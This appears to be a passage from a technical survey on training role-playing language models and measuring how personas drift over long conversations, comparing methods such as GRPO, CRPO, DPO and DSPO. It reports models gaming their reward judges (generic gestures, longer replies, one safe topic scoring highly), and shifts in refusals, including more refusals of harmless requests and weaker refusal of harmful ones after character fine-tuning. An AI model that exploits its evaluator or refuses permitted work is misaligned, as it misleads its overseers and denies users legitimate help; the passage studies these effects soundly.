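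*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO, which favours replies scoring above their group's average, raised Qwen2.5 7B's overall score on the role-play benchmark CoSER from 41.3 to 45.8 but lowered its character fidelity score from 37.4 to 34.5. During training, the model kept producing gestures and lines that could fit almost any character, and the judge model that supplied the rewards scored them highly.

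The paper's remedy, RAPO, adjusts the weight of tokens that depend on the character. For each token, it compares how uncertain the model is with and without the character's profile. Where the profile makes a clear difference, the token counts for up to 20% more in a good reply and up to 10% less in a bad one. The overall score rose to 47.7. RAPO avoided the drop in character fidelity that GRPO caused, but fidelity was still only 37.5, almost the same as before training.

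Most of RAPO's training data comes from *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which combines human-like reasoning with reinforcement learning. *HER*'s format separates a character's private thoughts from visible actions and speech, so a trainer can check both Mara's line and whether her reason for saying it fits her. With an ordinary pair of finished replies, the trainer can't check the reason. The RAPO experiments don't include *HER*'s own model, so they provide no evidence that *HER*'s training works better than DPO.

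*CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes GRPO in three ways. It scores task performance and the character's style separately, adds to each group a reply written without the character's profile as a bad example, and lets the model move further from the reference model for characters whose lines are harder to predict.

Separate scores matter when a whole group of replies is bland. Suppose four of Mara's replies score 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for style, and her recent replies averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. As in the earlier example, GRPO gives the last reply an advantage of +1.73, even though it is still bland. CRPO compares it with the recent average, which gives (0.3 − 0.6) / 0.1 = −3. However, Tang and colleagues describe a later step that normalises the style scores within the group. Applied as described, this step would cancel the comparison with the recent average,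 and the contrast would have to come from the generic reply.

Qwen3-8B was trained on 650 examples from CharacterBench and tested on the same benchmark, which gives scores out of 5. PPO in the table is an older reinforcement learning method.

| Training | Average | Fit with profile's attributes | Human-likeness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 4.56 | 3.45 | 3.27 |
| SFT | 3.67 | 4.73 | 3.03 | 3.08 |
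| GRPO | 3.83 | 4.19 | 3.41 | 3.30 |
| PPO | 3.90 | 4.84 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| CRPO | 4.04 | 4.99 | 3.30 | 3.13 |

(The attributes column uses the benchmark's automatically written questions.) CRPO had the best average and an almost perfect score for attributes, but its replies were less human-like and less engaging than the untrained model's. The average was 3.94 without the generic reply and 3.81 without separate scoring, so separate scoring contributed more.

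CharacterBench somewhat favours CRPO, because part of the reward depends on whether the model identifies the right focus in its reasoning, such as memory or emotion, and these categories correspond to the benchmark's dimensions. On SocialBench, which was not used in training, CRPO raised the average from 0.769 to 0.802, compared with 0.776 for GRPO. The human evaluation used conversations of only four turns.

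Neither CRPO nor RAPO was compared with DPO on the same starting model and data. Tang and colleagues list some models that other researchers trained with DPO, including *RoleMRC*'s Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 3.68, but these used different starting models and data from CRPO. The results against SFT are mixed. Without the written reasoning, RAPO scored higher than SFT on CharacterBench (3.73 against 3.57) and CharacterEval (3.16 against 3.10), but lower on CoSER (44.7 against 45.7).

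Reinforcement learning also takes more computation. RAPO generates five replies for each of its 30,000 contexts, so a single pass produces 150,000 replies to score, whereas DPO can reuse 30,000 labelled pairs repeatedly. It therefore makes sense to try DPO first and add reinforcement learning if the model's remaining faults no longer resemble the rejected replies and the trainer has a reward that agrees with human judgements.

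### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy soon reaches 100%, but new replies are no better | The pairs contain a shortcut | Whether a model trained without the profiles does equally well |
| The margin grows while chosen replies become much less likely | Both replies are losing probability, perhaps because they are near copies | Each reply's change per token, and what the model now writes instead |
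| Mara says "Aye" in every line | Chosen replies have more character markers than rejected ones | Markers per reply, compared with the chosen replies; meaning, scored separately from style |
| Familiar characters improve, but new ones don't | The model has memorised characters or seen too few | Replies for held-out characters with reworded profiles |
| Replies keep getting longer | The labels favour length | Median length at each checkpoint, and the judge's accuracy when the shorter reply is better |
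| Mathematics or instruction following gets worse | Narrow data, too high a learning rate or too many passes | General tests before SFT, after SFT and after DPO |
| Replies become repetitive or garbled | The model has moved too far from the reference | Earlier checkpoints, a higher β and a lower learning rate |
| The reward rises, but people see no improvement | The model is exploiting the judge | Blind human comparisons and a judge that played no part in training |

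## Measuring whether a persona lasts through a long conversation

The gains reported so far were measured mostly on single replies and short exchanges, and even *CPO*'s test of whole conversations stopped at 15 turns. A model playing Mara could pass such tests and still sound like an assistant after an hour. To detect this, a tester has to hold a long conversation and measure the persona at several points. This is harder than judging one reply because the questions and Mara's circumstances change during the conversation.

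### Three test designs

The most direct method is to score every reply. This shows when Mara first offers someone five coping strategies, but it compares answers to different questions. If the user asks about her brother at turn 5 and wants a shortbread recipe at turn 50, the later reply gives her less chance to show her persona. A lower score could then be due to the question rather than the length of the conversation. Running the conversation again with the questions in a different order helps separate these two effects. Scoring replies one at a time also misses contradictions between them, which is why Abdulhai and colleagues compare lines with each other as well as with the profile.

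Another method is to repeat the same probe question. The tester copies the conversation at turns 10, 20 and 30, asks Mara in each copy what matters most to her, and discards the copies so that the probes don't affect the real conversation. Because the question stays the same, any change in the answer must come from the conversation or from chance. But like a personality questionnaire, this method only records how Mara describes herself, and she may act differently when the trawlerman's wife asks if he will come home.

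The tester can also record one long conversation, cut it off after different numbers of rounds (a round is one user message and one reply), and insert the same test after each cut. Reusing one recording makes it practical to ask hundreds of questions at each point. But an unrelated question, such as a request to convert a number to binary, is odd after a long talk about the missing trawler, so the answer partly reflects how the model handles interruptions. The recorded user also can't react to a slip, flatter Mara or argue with her.

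### Measuring drift as a distance

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, turned repeated probes into a number. Their system generates conversations between two models, one of which plays a person seeking advice or support. Before the conversation starts, they ask this persona what principles guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They ask again at set turns, and an embedding model E converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The drift at turn t is

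drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation and Aₜ the answer at turn t. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Identical answers therefore have a drift of 0, and answers with a cosine of 0.85 have a drift of 0.15.

The formula compares Mara with her earlier self and never consults her profile. Here are three invented pairs of answers to the question about motivation, with the distance one would expect:

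| Before the conversation | Later | Expected drift | Is the later answer in character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keeping busy. House is quiet." | "Finding out who kept his letter from me." | Large | Yes, if her brother's letter has just arrived |
| "Keeping busy. House is quiet." | "I find it so rewarding to stay active, especially when home feels quiet!" | Small | No, her voice has gone |
| "Personal growth and helping others." | "Helping others and growing as a person." | Small | No, and neither was the first |

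The middle case follows from Luo and Laban's justification for the measure, which assumes that embeddings hardly change when a text is paraphrased. When Mara loses her voice, her replies keep the same content but use the wrong wording, so they are paraphrases of what she would say in character. The better the assumption holds, the less the measure can detect this kind of drift.

Luo and Laban used the formula to test whether changing the speaker labels each model sees would reduce drift. Chat models are trained on lines labelled "user" and "assistant", and in a conversation between two models these labels can cause a model to confuse its own lines with its partner's. Relabelling them "self" and "partner" lowered the average drift for all three models and all three questions, by 0.006 to 0.042. All the reductions except the smallest were statistically significant.

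The relabelling also stopped echoing, in which a model adopts its partner's role, as when a model playing someone who wants advice starts giving it. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary labels, depending on which models were talking, and in none with the new labels. Some apparent persona drift may therefore be confusion about who is speaking, so it makes sense to rule this out first when testing Mara with a user simulator. The drift test stopped at 20 messages, about ten from each speaker, so it can't show what happens in a much longer conversation.

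### Eight characters over 102 rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight characters, including the office manager Michael Scott, the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Gaston. The system prompt described each character in about 100 words. As a baseline, each model also held the same conversations without a persona.

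The study used two kinds of conversation, each 102 rounds long. In the interviews, the user asked questions that GPT-4o had written about the character's childhood, work, tastes and hopes. In the task conversations, the user's messages came from PRISM, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. These messages asked for help with things like a four-day trip to Lyon or a recipe for shortbread. The researchers ran every conversation twice, with the messages in a different order each time.

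A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for knowledge of the character's background, for style and for avoiding out-of-character remarks. All three scores fell in both task conversations and interviews. In task conversations, replies were significantly worse by round 7 than at the start, and they never recovered. In interviews, the drop became significant only in the last rounds, so a tester who stopped at round 15 would have missed it.

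The models also drifted back towards their usual manner rather than becoming incoherent. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave each character a 44-question personality interview after different numbers of rounds. The answers moved away from the character's known personality and towards that of the same model without a persona. The vocabulary changed in the same way. At the start, Gemini's replies as Gaston were recognisable by words such as "magnificent", and its replies without a persona by phrases such as "as an AI". The characters' typical words then became rarer, and those of the model without a persona became more common. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two kinds of reply had fallen by 41%.

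The interviews did worse on the inserted tests than on the scores for each reply. Answers about events in a character's life or the character's expertise were significantly worse at every cut after the start, the first of which came after only 11 rounds. Interviews and task conversations did not differ significantly on this test. A character can evidently keep giving good answers about favourite books and childhood memories while its answers to new questions about the story get worse. One possible reason is that the earlier interview replies supply a style to copy but not the facts that the new questions require.

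The longest conversations had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and all of them fit within the model's context limit. Models kept the persona less well in task conversations than in interviews with the same number of tokens, so length alone can't explain the difference. Larger models lost less of the persona, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones.

### Better behaviour as the character fades

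Luz de Araujo and colleagues inserted tests of instruction-following and safety at the same points. The table describes the models with a persona:

| Test | At the start, against the baseline | During interviews | During task conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions | Worse | Improved to about the baseline's level | Improved, then got worse |
| Strict rules about wording and format | Less accurate | Went up and down without a trend | Declined slightly |
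| Refusing harmful requests | Refused fewer | Refused more | Refused more |
| Refusing harmless requests | Refused more | Refused even more | Refused fewer |

The refusal results are the most reliable. On a sample of 50 replies, the judge and a human rater agreed almost perfectly about what counted as a refusal (κ = 0.96). For everyday instructions, their agreement was barely better than chance (κ = 0.12), partly because both answers were often acceptable, so those results are weak evidence. A script, rather than the judge, checked whether replies followed the strict rules, but at most points the scores did not differ significantly from those at the start.

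Two examples from Gemma 3 27B illustrate the refusal rows. Playing Lestat, it answered a question about causing someone pain at the start of a conversation but refused to answer it after 102 rounds of interview. Playing the witch Mary Sibley, it first helped to stage a massacre for a television show but later refused the same harmless request.

The greater caution about harmful requests seems to result from the model losing the character. This matters for preference training because Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a character makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. If training also makes the character last, the weaker refusals may last too. A trainer should repeat the refusal tests late in a conversation as well as at the beginning.

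### Forty stories in which the persona held

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, found no comparable decline. They stopped 40 stories and scripts 50% to 70% of the way through and had language models play the characters from there. They repeated this with six models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. At five points in each story, they interviewed the characters about their knowledge, relationships and traits. They ran these interviews in copies so that the questions wouldn't affect the story.

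A judge model graded the answers out of 100. The average scores for the three subjects ranged from about 87 to 96, and the median slope over the five interviews was zero for all six models. A minority of characters could still have done worse without changing the median. A persona counted as present if the character scored at least 80 for both traits and relationships in four of the five interviews and did not know another character's secrets in the first interview. Between 17% and 34% of characters failed this test, depending on the model.

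The two studies differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, from 2025 | Six, from 2026 |
| Length | 102 rounds | Median of 18 rounds, at most 40 |
| Text given to the model | Up to 60,000–110,000 tokens by the end | About 3,500–6,300 tokens per call on average |
| Profile | About 100 words, before the conversation | About 2,000 words in the published example, after the recent history |
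| Setting | Interviews and everyday tasks | Scenes with other characters |
| Scoring | High marks need a strong portrayal | Full marks unless the answer violates the profile |

Newer models may well hold a persona better, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in 23 recent models during long coding sessions and found the most in Kimi K2.6, one of the six models that kept their characters in ANIMASK. A recent model can therefore be stable in one setting and drift in another. The persona in the coding sessions was the model's default assistant, not an assigned character, so the result doesn't predict how Kimi would play Mara.

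The form of the prompt seems a more likely cause. ANIMASK puts the whole profile into every prompt, after the recent events and therefore closer to where the model starts writing. It keeps older events only as short notes in the character's own words, and the prompt includes just the latest eight. A 100-word profile at the top of a 100,000-token conversation is a much smaller share of the model's input.

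The story setting also helps a persona last, because every scene gives the character something to want or fear and nobody makes unrelated requests, such as asking for a recipe. The closest equivalent in the other study is the interviews, where the scores for each reply also held up well beyond round 18, so the two studies may not disagree on this point. The round counts aren't directly comparable, though, because an ANIMASK round can contain several actions by several characters.

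The scoring method explains why the marks are high better than it explains why they stay flat. A bland answer that contradicts nothing in the profile loses no points. When Zhang and colleagues removed the personas and left GPT-5.5 with only names, locations and factual memories, the median score for traits was still 90, so a score in the nineties is less impressive than it looks. But the scale can evidently detect a decline, because the average traits score of the characters without personas fell by 13 points between the first interview and the last. The averages with a persona stayed within five points of where they began.

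A direct test would be to run the 102-round conversations twice with the same models, once with the profile only at the top and once with it repeated before each reply. If the persona lasted only when the profile was repeated, the placement of the profile would be the main reason for the difference.

### Knowing the character and acting like it

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the characters acted as their profiles implied. They examined 3,846 decisions and reran each with the persona removed. A judge placed every action on a five-step scale: yield, hold back, press on, oppose openly, or cross a line by force, threat, theft or deception. Among characters who passed the interviews, about three-quarters of the actions chosen without a persona already fell within the range the profile supported. The persona moved an action to a different step within that range in only 7% to 18% of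 cases.

One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude played her, she said so in every interview and scored 100 for traits each time. But when her profile called for forceful action, she made the same, more cautious choice that the model made without her persona. Across all the characters, trait scores barely correlated with how often the persona changed a decision (rank correlations between −0.22 and 0.09).

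A tester who uses probe questions therefore also needs scenes in which Mara has a reason to lie, spread over the whole conversation. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a lie at turn 80 is a change from how she behaved at turn 2.

### Fine-tuning on real speakers

Merrill and Srivastava (2025) offer some evidence in *Point of Order* that training can reduce drift. They fine-tuned three large open models on transcripts of a school board, a district council and an appeals court, then had the models simulate meetings by speaking as the real participants. A classifier trained on the real transcripts predicted each speaker from the words alone. If its accuracy changed between the first and last tenth of a simulation, the speakers had become more or less recognisable.

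Without fine-tuning, accuracy changed by an average of 12.8 percentage points, counting both increases and decreases. With fine-tuning, the average change was 8.0 points, and the change was smaller in 12 of 18 comparisons. The training was supervised fine-tuning on what each person actually said, without rejected replies, so the result is not evidence for preference training.

It is also limited evidence about long conversations. The simulations were long, but the models saw only the latest 1,024 tokens of each one, so they never had to follow the instructions about whom to play alongside a long history. A second measure, the share of lines that a classifier accepts as typical of the intended speaker, doesn't support the finding. Averaged over the three kinds of meeting, this share drifted more after fine-tuning in four of the six comparisons between matching versions.

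Stability is only useful if the persona was recognisable to begin with, since a model that never resembled anyone could have zero drift. After fine-tuning, the classifier identified the right speaker for only 20% to 33% of lines, up from 11% to 20%.

The direction of the change is also unclear. Merrill and Srivastava write that fine-tuned speakers often became more recognisable as a meeting went on, and suggest that the simulation came to look more like the training data. But their chart's caption defines drift as the early score minus the late one, which would reverse that reading. This doesn't affect the averages of 0.128 and 0.080, which don't depend on direction.

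### Why personas might fade

The simplest explanation is that the profile has less effect as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024), who found that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds and suggested that the system prompt loses influence as more text follows it. That explanation would fit ANIMASK, where the text is short and the profile comes late.

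But the content of the conversation probably matters as well as its length. Task conversations weakened the characters more than equally long interviews did. In ContextEcho, replacing the history of a coding session with a summary did not reliably undo the drift, though a shorter text should have helped if length were the cause. Earlier replies also serve as examples, so fifty recipes written in an assistant's manner show the model how to answer the next request.

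*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues) helps explain where the models end up. The researchers compared a model's internal activity across many roles and found that the main difference ran along a single direction, which tracks how close the model is to its default assistant. Pushing the activity away from the assistant made models more likely to identify as someone else, which is causal evidence that this direction affects the persona a model adopts.

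However, the drift they measured was away from the assistant, and was strongest in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. The theory suggests that requests for recipes would pull Mara towards the assistant more strongly than a talk about grief would. The task conversations fit this prediction, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't measure the models' internal activity. Recording it at each cut would show whether Gaston moves along this direction as his persona fades.

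A third proposal is that long conversations have attractor states, patterns that many different conversations approach and then rarely leave. Ko and Geiping (2026) argue for this in *Attractor states emerge in multi-turn LLM conversations*. The ANIMASK stories behaved similarly. They had nothing in common at the start, but they became calmer and colder than the authors' own continuations and tended to stall, with the characters keeping their goals and waiting. Only seven of 240 ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. The system's rules contributed to this, because they ended a story after two rounds without a material change.

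The characters mostly kept their personas in these stories, so an attractor can shape what characters do without changing how they describe themselves. Two models could reach an attractor by reinforcing each other's habits. Mutual reinforcement can't explain the drift in the 102-round conversations, where the user's messages were fixed in advance and only the model's own earlier replies could reinforce it.

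### The missing test of preference training

None of the four studies of characters and speakers (Persistent Personas, ANIMASK, SPASM and Point of Order) tested a role-playing model trained on preference pairs in conversations of any length, so they don't show whether training a model to prefer Mara's replies over an assistant's makes her persona last longer. The pairs could help by making the assistant's manner less likely in every context. But they might not help if nearly all of them come from the first few turns, because the model would have had little training in staying in character after a long history of recipes.

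A fair test would compare the same model before and after preference training, using the same profile and user messages, in both interviews and task conversations. It would report the starting score and the decline separately. For example, if training raises Mara's score at the first round from 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5, and both versions lose one point by round 100, the trained model still ends higher, at 3.5 against 2.5, but its persona fades just as fast. An average over the whole conversation would show a one-point gain, which readers could easily mistake for evidence of a more stable persona.

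## Training on whole conversations

A model can't learn from pairs of single replies how its replies work together over a conversation. In one of *PersonaArena*'s test scenes, Qwen3-32B plays Henry Long, a hesitant supermarket owner who is choosing tyres. Henry takes a small leather-bound notebook from his inside pocket five times in three rounds. Each action is plausible on its own, so a judge who saw only one of them would have no reason to object.

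*DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar habit in a character who ends every reply with a question. "Did something happen?" sounds attentive the first time a distressed user reads it. A judge that scores each reply separately gives the same high mark each time, but after several such questions the user can tell that the character isn't listening.

Single-reply training also doesn't teach the model to continue after its own mistakes. Suppose a pair for Mara starts after nine good messages that someone else wrote. The model learns what to say after those messages, but in a real conversation it has to continue from its own. If it started to sound like an assistant at message 4, it may never have trained on a history like that. Training can include such mistakes only if the model writes several turns in a row with a partner who responds to each one.

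### Building conversations ten turns at a time

DynSess does this with a user simulator and a search over segments of conversation. A turn here is one user message and one reply.

1. A language model reads the character's profile and writes a short profile of a user who might talk to the character.
2. Doubao-1.5-pro-character, a commercial role-playing model, plays the user. Its prompt tells it to act like a "lazy user", who writes 10 to 20 words at a time and doesn't start new topics.
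3. Two models from a pool of five each play the character for ten turns, starting from the same point in the conversation.
4. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each ten-turn segment and scores it.
5. The better segment joins the conversation, and the two segments together form a preference pair.
6. The search repeats steps 3 to 5 until the conversation has 50 turns.

Because both segments continue the same history, a difference in their scores can't come from what happened earlier. The search covered 2,000 characters, and the researchers used the finished conversations as SFT data for Qwen3-32B. Five steps per character give 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers used 6,000 of them for preference training.

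The judge scores four dimensions from 1 to 5. Role consistency loses marks if the character's voice fades into a generic one, or if the character gives up its position under provocation. Human-likeness loses marks for repeated sentence patterns, and contextual coherence for forgotten facts and circular discussions. Interactive ability loses marks if the user has to introduce every new topic. For each dimension,

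score = clip(b + Σ w, 1, 5)

where b is a neutral starting mark, the weights w are positive for good signs and negative for faults, and "clip" keeps the result between 1 and 5. (The published prompts ask the judge for a whole-number score directly, so it isn't clear how the weights enter.)

All four dimensions count equally, which could be a problem for Mara. The interactive rubric rewards suspense and new conflicts, and penalises replies that leave the user with nothing to answer. A character who says little may therefore score low on this dimension, offsetting a higher score on another.

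To check the judge, three annotators held 50-turn conversations with five models, using eight characters, and ranked the models. The table shows how often each kind of automatic judge put two models in the same order as the annotators:

| Dimension | Whole session, with rubric | Whole session, no rubric | Single replies, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive ability | 83% | 73% | 20% |
| Human-likeness | 77% | 67% | 53% |
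| Role consistency | 67% | 63% | 43% |
| Contextual coherence | 73% | 70% | 63% |

On interactive ability, the judge that saw only single replies ranked most pairs of models in the opposite order from humans, scoring below the 50% expected from guessing. Reading the whole session improved results on every dimension. However, the comparison included only five models, which form just ten distinct pairs, and the best judge was weakest on role consistency, the dimension most closely related to the persona.

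### A DPO loss for ten replies

The preference training, which Zhang and colleagues call DSPO, applies the DPO loss to a segment τ instead of a reply:

L = −log σ(β(Δ(τ⁺) − Δ(τ⁻)))

Δ(τ) = Σₜ [log π(aₜ | P, Hₜ) − log π₀(aₜ | P, Hₜ)]

Here aₜ is the character's reply in turn t, P is the profile, and Hₜ is everything before that reply, including the user's latest message. The loss doesn't train the model to write the user's messages.

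The sum makes it hard to assign credit to individual replies. Suppose Mara's losing segment has nine good replies and one list of coping strategies. The loss pushes all ten down with the same overall strength, because the label applies to the whole segment. With enough pairs, this partly corrects itself, because good replies also appear in winning segments, where training pushes them up, while the lists should appear mostly in losing ones. But the model needs more data to learn to avoid the lists this way than it would from pairs that isolate them.

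The sum also changes the effect of β, because the push now weakens after a much smaller change to each reply. The trained model's replies averaged about 72 tokens in the tests, so ten of them have about 720. With β = 0.1, an average change of 0.015 per token is enough to cut the push to a fifth of its starting strength, compared with 0.85 for two 13-token replies.

In ordinary DPO, the factor Z(x) cancels because both replies have the same context. The contexts of two different conversations differ after the first turn, so the factor may not cancel. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) derive a version in which the factor is the same constant for every turn. It then cancels only if both segments have the same number of turns, as they do in DynSess.

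The method also limits the comparison to part of each conversation. GPT-4o finds a turn where a conversation went wrong, and the model generates five new continuations from just before that turn. GPT-4o then picks out the part of the best continuation that made it better than the original, and the loss compares this part with an equally long part of the original. The loss therefore no longer penalizes replies that came before the mistake. Differences in the partner's behavior can also make one conversation better for reasons unrelated to the model, and restarting just before the mistake leaves less room for them.

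Ma and colleagues tested this on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of social situations such as negotiations. The score averages how well the character reaches a private goal (0 to 10) and the effect on the relationship (−5 to 5):

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 5.16 |
| More SFT, on the better conversations | 5.17 |
| DPO on single replies | 5.34 |
| Two methods that compare whole sessions | 5.43 and 5.45 |
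| Comparison of selected segments | 5.63 |

Assigning credit to parts of a conversation worked better here than assigning it to whole sessions, and imitating the better conversations barely helped. However, these scores don't measure persona consistency, because a negotiator can reach a goal while sounding nothing like the assigned character.

### What human raters found

DynSess also has an on-policy version, GSRPO, which trains on conversations the current model produces. The model generates eight conversations for each character, and the judge scores them. GSRPO calculates the advantage as GRPO does, but uses the same advantage for every reply in a conversation.

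Three annotators compared these methods on 100 characters that were not in the training data. All four preference and reinforcement learning methods started from the model that had imitated the searched conversations:

| Training of Qwen3-32B | What the reward or label covers | Average | Role consistency | Interactive ability | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without the search | – | 3.22 | 3.41 | 3.12 | 3.16 |
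| SFT on searched conversations | – | 3.32 | 3.52 | 3.21 | 3.31 |
| then DPO | Single replies | 3.22 | 3.30 | 3.19 | 3.22 |
| then GRPO | Single replies | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.20 | 3.32 |
| then DSPO | Ten-turn segments | 3.37 | 3.56 | 3.23 | 3.34 |
| then GSRPO | Whole sessions | 3.35 | 3.46 | 3.39 | 3.25 |

(The average includes contextual coherence.)

DPO on single replies cancelled the gain from the searched conversations, while DSPO added a little to it. This is the best evidence for training on longer stretches of conversation, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they made the single-reply pairs. If those pairs were worse than the DSPO data, that could account for some of the difference.

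With reinforcement learning, the advantage almost disappears. GSRPO's average score was only 0.01 higher than GRPO's, and GRPO scored higher on every dimension except interactive ability. GSRPO also lowered role consistency from its starting point, so scoring whole sessions doesn't by itself make a persona more consistent.

The margins are also small, with DSPO scoring 0.04 above the starting model and 0.01 above GRPO on role consistency. Its score is significantly higher than every other model's in the paper's main comparison, including Doubao's 3.47, but that comparison leaves out the starting model and GRPO. The paper reports no test showing that DSPO itself improved role consistency.

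Each test conversation began with up to 50 turns from the search, and the model under test then continued for only ten turns, which limited how far its own mistakes could build up. Other models had written the opening, so the test partly brings back the fixed history that DynSess is meant to avoid. The researchers don't break down the scores by the length of the opening, so the results don't show whether the persona fades more slowly after training.

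No conversation in training or testing went much beyond 50 turns either, so the study could have missed a late decline like the one Luz de Araujo and colleagues found in their interviews.

### Where the judge and the raters disagree

The automatic judge gave the on-policy model, GSRPO, the highest score, 4.46 compared with 4.28 for DSPO. Human raters scored GSRPO slightly below DSPO, at 3.35 and 3.37. The disagreement is clearest on human-likeness, where GSRPO raised the judge's score from 4.13 to 4.50 while the human score fell from 3.31 to 3.25. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on-policy training is more prone to fitting the quirks of the evaluator used to reward it.

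Length may be one of those quirks. GSRPO's replies averaged 80 tokens, compared with 72 for DSPO and 58 to 70 for the models from other developers. The researchers attribute the extra length to the character taking more initiative, but a judge that favours longer replies would produce the same pattern.

The judge's preferences probably affected the DSPO pairs as well. It scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 well above Doubao (4.35 against 3.96), but people preferred Doubao (3.38 against 3.24). Both models were in the pool that wrote the segments, so when the search compared these two, the judge probably chose Claude's segment more often than people would have. Each segment also carries the style of the model that wrote it, so DSPO could teach the style of the model the judge favours instead of better characterisation.

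The user simulator is another source of bias. When the researchers replaced Doubao with Qwen-plus-character as the user, the ranking of four models by average score stayed the same, but individual scores changed more. GPT-5.4 fell from 3.80 to 3.35 on interactive ability, dropping from joint first to third. None of the four had trained with the simulator, so the check can't show whether DynSess's own models have adapted to it. Those models learned to lead a partner who contributes very little, so a user with plans for the story might find them pushy.

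### Rewarding each line as the conversation unfolds

Abdulhai and colleagues also have the model play out conversations, but they reward each line separately. They train models to play a patient talking to a therapist, a student talking to a teacher, and a partner in casual chat. Without this training, a model playing a depressed patient may become cheerful after a few kind words, which makes it useless for testing a therapist.

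Their three consistency measures can be written with a judge J(x, y), which gives 1 if y is consistent with x and 0 if it isn't. Let P be the profile and r₁ to r_T the character's lines. Prompt-to-line consistency is then

C₁ = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

Line-to-line consistency takes each line's worst match with an earlier one:

C₂ = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

If the fifth of five lines contradicts the first and there are no other conflicts, three of the four later lines pass and C₂ is 0.75. Q&A consistency uses K questions about the character:

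C₃ = (1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

Here aₖ is the right answer to question k according to the profile, and âₜₖ is the answer after turn t.

Any of these could serve as a reward, but the training used only the first, which is cheaper to compute and agreed fairly well with human judgements. Llama 3.1 8B played the simulated person, Llama 3.1 70B judged each line, and PPO updated the smaller model. The researchers compared the result with SFT and with KTO, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad instead of from pairs:

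| Prompt-to-line consistency | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The paper's headline claim is that training cuts inconsistency by more than 55%. Its results instead give the relative rise in consistency over the untrained model: 58.5% for chat, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. If inconsistency means the share of lines that fail, the cuts are larger, at about 95%, 97% and 72% respectively. For chat, failures fell from 38.1% of lines to 1.9%.

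The choice of baseline matters just as much. In casual chat, SFT had already reduced failures to 2.0%, so PPO added almost nothing. PPO had a real advantage over SFT only for the student and the patient. Even there, SFT may be a weak baseline, because the model apparently imitated all the generated lines, including inconsistent ones. With KTO, the student and the patient did much worse than with no training. KTO is the closest of these methods to preference training on a fixed dataset, but the experiment didn't include DPO, which might have done better.

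This study also comes closer than most to testing whether training slows persona drift. These are the patient's scores in conversations of different lengths:

| Lines in the conversation | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

The PPO patient scores higher than the untrained model in the shortest conversations, and its score falls less between the shortest and longest, by about 0.08 compared with 0.17. This is encouraging, but each score comes from about ten conversations, and the standard deviations for PPO are between 0.13 and 0.18. The scores are averages over whole conversations, so they don't show how the last lines compare with the first. Conversation length includes both speakers' lines, so the patient has only about 30 lines in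 the longest conversations. The test also reused existing profiles and the same therapist model.

### When the reward is also the test

PPO trained the model to raise prompt-to-line consistency, and both tables above use that measure, so the rise mainly shows that the model learned to get higher scores from its judge.

This judge evaluates each line without the rest of the conversation. In one of the paper's sample conversations, Anaís García is a social work student whose profile mentions her family, volunteering, street art, yoga, poetry and cooking. All five of her lines are about food bringing people together, and two begin "Thank you for your interest in my story, Ethan." The conversation still scores a perfect 1.0. Abdulhai and colleagues' line-to-line measure wouldn't penalize the repetition either, because repeating yourself isn't a contradiction. A model could therefore earn nearly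 the maximum reward by staying on one safe subject.

The judge also makes plain mistakes. In another example, it writes that each of a student's five lines fits the profile, but then gives the answer that means "contradiction" for three of them, so the student scores 0.4. Some of the inconsistency measured in the untrained student may therefore have come from the judge's errors.

On a general test of following instructions, the trained model won 22.5% of comparisons, about the same as the original model's 22.9%. GPT-4o mini gave the trained patient only 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness, but the researchers don't report these scores for the untrained patient, so the low scores may not be due to training. They write that human ratings support the gains, but they don't give separate ratings for the trained and untrained models.

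### Splitting ranked scenes into ordinary pairs

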